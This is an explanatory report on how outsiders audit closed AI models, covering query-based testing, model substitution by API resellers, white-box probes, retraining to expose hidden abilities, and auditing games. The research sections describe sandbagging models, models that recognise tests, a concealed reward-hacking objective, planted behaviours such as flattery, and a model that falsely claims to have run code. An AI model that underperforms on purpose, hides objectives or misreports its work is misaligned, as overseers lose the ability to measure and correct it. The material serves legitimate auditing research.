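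Charnock and colleagues note that reasoning text can show whether a model failed at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, customers never see Claude's raw reasoning. They can get a summary, though many models omit it by default, and they pay the same with or without it. On an earlier page, *extended thinking*, Anthropic tells customers who need the full text to contact its sales team and explains that a different model writes the summary. A tester who looks for signs of deception in a summary therefore relies on the second model to have kept the relevant sentence.

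Testers who use the API write their own system instructions, so they test the model without those of the owner's chat product. Testers who use the chat product test the whole system, but they can't remove its instructions to see what effect they have.

### An owner who recognises the audit

Testing also depends on the owner treating testers like other users. Regulators often announce audits in advance, and many testers use published benchmark questions that a simple program could recognise. An owner could send those requests to a better model or apply stricter filters to them. Routing and Fable 5's silent weakening of some answers show that the technology to do this already exists.

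Companies sometimes monitor the people examining them, as a case from social media shows. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which regulators in Japan were searching for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam ads, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks.

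A model's owner may be able to pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose an auditor checks whether a lending model approves two groups at similar rates, using 200 applicants from each. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the gap between the groups exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point, the owner can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. The auditor could include applicants whose true results it already knows, perhaps from the public version of the service. But if 50 of the 400 were such applicants and the owner couldn't tell which, the auditor would still catch at least one of the changes less than a quarter of the time.

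Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit in a larger set of cases. The owner answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor reads only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique that hides from the owner which ones. An owner who wants to be confident of passing must falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. The method requires the owner's cooperation, so a regulator would need the power to compel it.

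An owner can cheat an audit even if the auditor chooses the questions carefully. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study an owner who answers honestly during an audit and then swaps in another model. The new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, since the auditor might repeat them, but it can answer everything else differently. This leaves little room to cheat if the auditor knows that the model is simple. For example, if the model approves everyone above a certain income, a few well-chosen questions reveal nearly all its other answers.

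If a model is flexible enough to fit any data, its developer can change all its other answers while keeping the audited ones the same. The researchers prove that, for such models, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. They conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access. The proof covers models that give yes-or-no answers, and the experiments used ordinary models for tables of data. Large language models are far more flexible, so the conclusion probably applies to them at least as strongly.

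*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an owner who lies during the audit. The auditor's best defence is to know some of the correct answers. If the owner also knows them, for instance because they come from a public dataset, the owner can always find a set of answers that looks fair and plausible. Private data gives some protection. To appear fair, the owner has to change some of the model's answers, which usually adds mistakes. If the auditor finds more mistakes than an unaltered model would make, there are grounds to suspect manipulation.

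In the experiments, which used US census records and photographs of celebrities, an owner could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Raising the number of test cases to as many as 5,000 made almost all unfairness detectable in a model that judged whether people in the photographs were smiling, but some remained undetectable in the other three cases. Smiles are easy to judge, so an honest owner's model makes few mistakes and extra ones are easy to notice. This is discouraging for audits of medical or legal advice, where even an honest owner's model makes many mistakes and experts may disagree about the right answer.

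Developers can manipulate an audit before anyone sends a query. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes developers who train many models and present the one that looks best on the measure an auditor will use. Queries reveal nothing wrong because the chosen model gives its real answers. Even retraining the model from the developer's code and data would not show that it was picked from many. The paper suggests that developers could register their plans in advance so that auditors can compare them with the code and data.

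### Testing which model an API serves

A tester also needs to know which model answered. An API may report a model's name, but that is only the host's claim. A host can save money by running a smaller model than the one it reports, or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with less precision.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for whether an API runs the same model as a trusted copy. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from each source. A program then compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matches. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should match about as closely as answers from the same source. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often this produces a difference at least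 as large.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The test also detected fine-tuning, and it nearly always detected when a different company's model had replaced the original. Models within the Llama family were harder to tell apart.

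"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports audits of 31 endpoints in summer 2024, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. The endpoints came from nine companies offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and each was compared with the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from Meta's versions: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as a different model would.

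A flag shows that the answers differ, but not why. The host may have quantized the model, or its software may mishandle a setting. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this, and its code is public, so others can repeat the check.

The main problem for outsiders is that they have no trusted copy of a closed model. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the owner's API, or the API's current answers with last month's. Neither comparison shows whether the API serves the model described in the owner's safety report. Cryptographic proof of which model answered could settle that, but the owner would have to provide it.

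Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest host could avoid detection. Asking a model its name works poorly, because the host can instruct it to give another one. Programs that recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Benchmarks also barely distinguished them. On MMLU, a broad exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%. A host could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

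Gao's test did worse here than in the original study. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time. On a larger one, it did no better than chance when the host sent a fifth of requests to the quantized version and the rest to the original. Logprobs gave a stronger signal, but comparing them requires an API that returns them and a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test can reliably catch a host determined to cheat. A more recent paper, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), presents a method for estimating the share of requests a reseller diverts this way, but it also requires reference answers from the genuine model.

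Model substitution is already affecting research. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied unofficial resellers, which serve people who can't get or afford official access, many of them in China. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers.

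The identity check is probabilistic, and the researchers do not extend their findings to the 14 services they didn't test. But a safety result obtained from one of these resellers may describe a different model. Some reseller endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official API, and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. Owners' restrictions on who may buy access help create this market, so the restrictions can make published research on the owners' models less reliable.

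A test published in November 2026 needs no trusted copy of the model, but it checks only whether a reseller delivers the reasoning effort a customer paid for. Many reasoning models let customers choose how much effort to request, and more effort usually costs more. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) repeatedly send a reseller the same kind of puzzle in pairs of requests, one at the paid level and one at a lower level, in random order. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. Leaving out ties, the answer at the paid level would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. The test stops once the evidence is strong enough, and it limits the risk of wrongly clearing a cheating reseller to 5%.

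The researchers audited seven resellers, and six failed on at least one model. Some reduced the effort that customers had paid for. Others increased it when customers had asked for little or none, which can bring in more money when a reseller charges by the token. A failure doesn't prove cheating, because extra effort may not improve a model's answers to these puzzles. The researchers could certify only 20 of the 27 models on which they tried the method. A reseller could also reduce effort and still pass. One that cut "maximum" effort to "high" might beat a comparison at "low", and one that learned to recognise the puzzles could give full effort to those alone. The test would also work on a model owner's API.

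### What querying does well

Querying is much better at proving that a fault exists than at ruling one out. One dangerous answer shows that the system can produce it, however the tester chose the question. Other people can repeat the request as long as the owner keeps that version available. Common faults also take few queries to find. If a failure affects one request in a hundred, about 300 random queries give a 95% chance of seeing it.

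Querying is also a good way to look for unequal treatment. A tester can change only the patient's ethnicity in a set of notes, send both versions several times and compare the summaries. The test can establish that the summaries differ, though not why, and the owner would find that result hard to dismiss.

Testing through ordinary accounts has an advantage over official audits because the model's owner may not know about the test. An auditor with special access could also use ordinary accounts to check whether the public gets the same answers the auditor does. This works only if the terms of use allow such testing and the test requests look like normal traffic.

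Outsiders have found important problems using only a system's results. Godinot and colleagues (2024) mention the news organisation ProPublica's story on COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica did not have the formula, so it compared the program's scores with what defendants later did. It reported that among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. Gao and colleagues found altered Llama models at companies that had not told customers of any change. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed anything that would affect the answers.

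## What access to weights, training data and internal records adds

Queries reveal little about how a model would respond to untested requests, which abilities it has but does not show, or what causes its faults. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to the model's internals and the developer's records to answer such questions. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument by hiding faults in models and seeing who could find them. The results support retraining models and searching training data as audit methods more clearly than they support reading a model's internal activity.

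### Reading internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A tester with white-box access can record these and train a probe, a small program that predicts one fact from them, such as whether the model is taking a test. If the probe works on new conversations, the activations contain that information, even if the model's written output doesn't reveal it.

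*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the answers of 11 models to see which better revealed that a model could recognise a test. The probes generally did better. For one billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while the model's own answers were right 50.8% of the time. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it.

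A probe also detects only what the tester already suspects. Other tools are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activations in words. Testers can also steer a model by changing its activations as it runs, for example to make it more honest, and then compare its answers with and without the change.

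### Searching with gradients

Auditors often want to find the input that makes a model behave worst. Suppose s(x) is the probability that a model gives a certain harmful answer to an input x. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient ∇s(x), which lists how s would change if each number in x rose slightly. The tester then takes a small step of size ε in the direction that raises s fastest, and repeats:

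x_new = x + ε∇s(x)

A small colour picture might consist of 150,000 numbers. A tester who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in one calculation. One who can only query the model could estimate it by changing one number at a time, but each step would take about 150,000 queries.

Gradient-based testing is harder on text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Testers can instead use the gradient to shortlist replacement words to try. This often finds prompts that look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to think of. Testers can also alter the model's activations directly instead of changing the text. A model that withstands this gives stronger assurance than one that has only withstood prompts, but a model that fails may still be safe in practice, since perhaps no real prompt produces those activations.

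Outsiders can get some of the benefit of access to weights without the owner's help. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by gradient search on open-weight models. They also acknowledge that some black-box search methods are competitive for attacking language models.

### Retraining a model to reveal what it hides

If a model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability or just not show it. Safety training often leaves the ability in place, and a little further training can bring it out.

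In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic compared retraining with other ways of finding hidden abilities. In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it. The first team prepared five models, of which three were harmless and two were sandbagging, or doing worse on a test than they could. The team could also give the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team.

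The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. They judged only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly suspecting all three harmless ones. A probe pointed to sandbagging in one model, but the odd habits also caused false alarms.

The auditors then had 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including the one the auditors had missed. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still judged only two of the five correctly. Retraining was therefore much better at recovering a hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Recovering the ability may be enough for a safety assessment, which is mainly meant to establish what the model can do. Hidden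 abilities may be harder to recover, though, when researchers haven't deliberately trained the model to hide them.

Retraining can also expose habits that appear only in unusual situations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model already inclined to behave in some way needs less training to do it all the time. The tester trains the model on a few hundred examples of the behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the trainable numbers change. The tester then repeats the training with all of them free to change, scores how strongly each version shows the behaviour, and calculates

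recovered share = score after limited training / score after full training

A recovered share much higher than for other behaviours, or for other models, suggests that the model already had the behaviour. The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their test prompts had not revealed this behaviour, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had failed to trigger.

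The tester has to suspect the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their existing fine-tuning services for such tests, so testers would not need to see the weights. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Training data, checkpoints and internal records

Testing a finished model cannot settle some of an auditor's questions about how the company made it, such as whether the training data contained patient records, pirated books or the questions from a medical exam. A model trained on the exam questions may score well through memorization.

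Searches of training data can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used datasets. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits missed a bias planted in a model unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. However, an AI system that scanned samples of the training data flagged planted examples. An auditor who searches an owner's data still has to trust that the owner has supplied all of it.

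Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. An auditor can compare them to find out which stage of training introduced a fault. If the developer says it has fixed the fault, the auditor can compare the versions from before and after the fix. The auditor can start by sending both versions the same queries, which requires no access to the weights, but comparing their activations can reveal more. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. However, training on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, so the method may work less well on ordinary training.

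Internal records help auditors decide what to test. If the owner's staff have already tested a model thoroughly in English, for example, an outside team with little time can focus on other languages. If the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from one country, the auditor knows which biases to look for. Records can also show how the company responded to a known fault.

### The hidden-objective experiment

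*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier auditing game. The researchers built a model with the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

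The experiment showed that auditors can find a model's hidden objective, but with only one model and four teams, it provides little evidence of how often they would succeed. Even if every team had been equally likely to succeed, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams did not all have the same access, and with so few of them it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

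The game also included no harmless models, so it did not measure how often auditors raised false alarms. In the sandbagging game, three of the auditors' four mistakes in the first phase were false alarms. Finally, researchers cannot repeat an investigation with participants who already know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using an AI agent as the auditor and testing it on 56 models. Each was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or arguing against AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained two copies on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the copies not to confess, using a weaker method on one of each pair and a stronger method on the other.

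The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model in each set-up, or 896 per set-up.

Three of the black-box tools change how the tester prompts the model. Prefilling lets the tester write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. The agent had these tools both with and without a helper model that generated many varied inputs.

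| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

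The three best tools were all black-box. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

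Reading activations helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by revealing features about regulation and criticism of government, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. Prefilling with a helper did slightly better, with 15.

The white-box results were poor partly because the agent often misused its tools. When the audited model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper software to matter less as agents improve.

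The results also don't show that an ordinary account is enough, because a chat window does not let users write the start of the model's answer or leave the chat format. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so auditors could not be penalised for suspecting a harmless one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with how researchers trained the models, and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. It is therefore unclear whether white-box tools would do better or worse in a real audit.

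### Levels of access for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose a way to describe how much access, information and time an owner gives an outside evaluator to test a model. They treat the three separately because an owner can be generous with one and strict with another. Information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own tests and its safeguards.

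Greater access in one area can partly make up for limits in another. For instance, evaluators who can see word probabilities can manage with less time. But evaluators with only a few days may not be able to read a large file of internal records.

The researchers define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They match these levels to the European Union's standards of "appropriate" access.

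| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without filters or safety training; raw reasoning; checkpoints | Topics left out of the training data, system instructions, statements about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in abilities |
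| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom retraining methods, full access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in abilities, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where secure tools allow white-box access |

Even AL1 gives evaluators far more access than ordinary customers get. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, because existing legal and technical safeguards can handle most of the remaining risk. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January 2026, and they reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

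The suggested uses leave a lot to judgment. The table gives no measure of when a significant jump becomes a step change. The suggested uses are also somewhat circular, because the access level depends on the model's capabilities and risks, which the evaluation is supposed to determine. An owner that underestimates its model could grant AL1 and get results that seem to confirm the estimate. One solution would be to start at AL2 and drop to AL1 only for updates that barely change a model evaluators have already examined.

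### How much owners publish

People outside these arrangements depend on what owners choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

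Seven companies submitted reports about their main model. The researchers compiled the reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources behind their models. The average was 15% on the basic properties of training data, such as its size and languages.

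Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only four published results from risk tests when they released their model.

The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall in 2025 does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had made the Index stricter and the list of companies had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Individual cases are better evidence. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, adds that 30% of the companies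 the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 points, although all three released the weights of the models that the Index assessed. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose much more, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model. The Index measures only whether companies disclose something, so a company could score well with statements that nobody outside can verify.

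### When black-box access is insufficient

Whether an auditor needs more than black-box access depends on what the auditor wants to know. Access to the weights would add little if the aim is to prove that a fault exists, measure a common one or compare how a system treats two groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It is reasonable to expect an auditor who asks for the weights to explain which question the auditor would use them to answer.

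The case for deeper access is much stronger when an owner says that its model cannot do something dangerous. Failed attempts to make the model do it are weak evidence if one training example might restore the ability, which an evaluator who can fine-tune the model can check. Access to records is even more clearly necessary for finding out what the training data contained or what the company knew before release, because the weights would rarely settle such questions.

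Casper and colleagues' argument is weakest where it relies on interpreting a model's internals to show that a fault is absent. Activations could in principle reveal a behaviour that no tester has triggered, but harmless habits have caused probes to give wrong results, and sparse autoencoders have produced clues that an investigator could not use. Casper and colleagues themselves described these methods as imperfect and said that nobody yet knew how to analyse large models thoroughly. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the activations therefore can't rule out a fault.

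An owner can allow several of the most useful kinds of access, such as fine-tuning, prefilling and searches of the training data, without handing over its model's weights. Because access can differ so much between audits, Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an audit that found no dangerous abilities included any attempt to restore them by retraining.

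## What customers can change and what the owner can withdraw

Most customers of a closed model want it to do a job well and keep doing so, and have no wish to audit it. Owners let customers adapt a model in several ways, but the owner decides which to offer and can usually change or end them later.

### What a customer can adjust

| Control | What the customer can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
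| Instructions | Tell the model its task, the facts to use and the format of its answers | The model may not follow them, and they do not switch off the owner's filters |
| Settings | Choose the maximum length of an answer, how much the model reasons and which tools it may use | The owner decides which settings exist |
| Fine-tuning through the owner's service | Train the model further on the customer's own examples | The owner chooses which models to offer, can reject the examples and keeps the result |
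| Pinned version | Ask for a dated version instead of the newest | It lasts until the owner retires that version |

If the customer has its own copy, instructions are the easiest of these to take elsewhere because they are only text. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored customers' instructions on its servers, and told customers to move the text into their own code. It set the same end date for its tool for building and running tests, which customers might have used to check a replacement model.

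A large customer can sometimes get the owner to relax a model's restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A small clinic with the same complaint would probably have had less success.

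Customers can pin a version of a model so that the owner's next release doesn't replace it. A developer who requests the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024 keeps the same weights when OpenAI releases a newer model. But the owner can still change the filters and the software and hardware that run the model.

### Fine-tuning on the owner's servers

Suppose a hospital wants summaries in the style its own doctors use, and has 500 sets of notes with a good summary of each. To fine-tune a closed model, it uploads a file of these pairs to the owner, who may check it for forbidden material. The hospital picks a model from the owner's list and sets a few options, such as how many times training should go through the examples. On the owner's servers, a program has the model predict each word of the doctors' summaries and adjusts the model's weights to make those words more likely. The hospital then receives a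 name for the new version, which it can use to send requests through the API, but it never gets the weights.

A cheap and common way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the new version uses

W_new = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 2dr numbers, while W holds d². With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. A company can therefore keep one copy of W in memory and serve many customers' versions from it. For the same reason, a hospital could do nothing with B and A alone, even if the owner handed them over.

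A hospital that has downloaded an open-weight model can do the same training on its own machines. It can also change all the weights, examine the activations, save a copy at each stage and return to an earlier one if a run makes the summaries worse. The notes stay on its own network, and it can keep using the trained model as long as it has computers to run it. But nobody outside the hospital checks the training examples, so a careless team could train away the model's refusals.

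OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning tool. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost it in July. The remaining customers cannot start new training from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January. A business that relies on a fine-tuned version of either model will then be unable to train a replacement with the same tool.

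### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had grown attached to the model, and after protests the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February. It said that subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had liked the model's warmth, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more ways to adjust them. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems if it includes people without a subscription, who could not choose GPT-4o. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people.

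Business customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, chatbots set up for a particular task, until 3 April. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs using a retired model moved automatically to the closest newer one. A company's instructions stayed the same but the model changed, so any tests the company had run no longer applied to its chatbot. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models it had offered as an improvement, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o's general retirement.

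Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer through the API. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises only three months for specialised variants, but these versions appear to be general models, and its list of retirements does not explain the shorter notice.

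### Routing and unannounced faults

An owner can also change which model answers without retiring any model. GPT-5 came to ChatGPT with a router that sends messages to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a reasoning model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. There is a good case for this if someone may be in danger, and a similar case for Anthropic's handover of risky requests from Fable 5. But it meant that some of the subscribers who had fought to keep GPT-4o were now getting answers from another model. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering when asked.

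Some changes are accidental, as when three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

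Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The remaining fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which under some conditions dropped the most probable one.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users had been complaining since early August, but these looked much like the usual complaints, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month.

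Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have helped, because the faults were outside the weights. The choice of host mattered more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers cannot check this. They can send the same test questions every day and compare the results, using the statistical tests for model substitution if the differences are small. Anthropic's experience suggests customers may notice a fault before the owner does.

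### The sale of Character.AI

A customer's arrangement with an owner can also end if the owner runs out of money. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later, a group of states told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy.

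The company planned to auction its platform on 1 December, together with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they said the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users, including minors, had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general also pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell" their personal information.

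*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the opening bid was $10 million, from a company formed a day earlier, and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) quotes Maryland's attorney general, who wanted the court to change the terms of the auction. That may be more realistic than stopping the auction, because a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and users who want to continue their conversations need the buyer to have them.

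US bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data, a court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to examine the sale. Because the court may still approve it, a hospital choosing a model would do better to insist that the owner delete the hospital's data quickly, so that little is left to sell.

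### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a far more powerful customer than any hospital. In 2026 it tried to make Anthropic change its terms of use.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Defense Department's terms were looser than the commercial ones but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

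On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

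Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier and said its restrictions were only contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department is using it.

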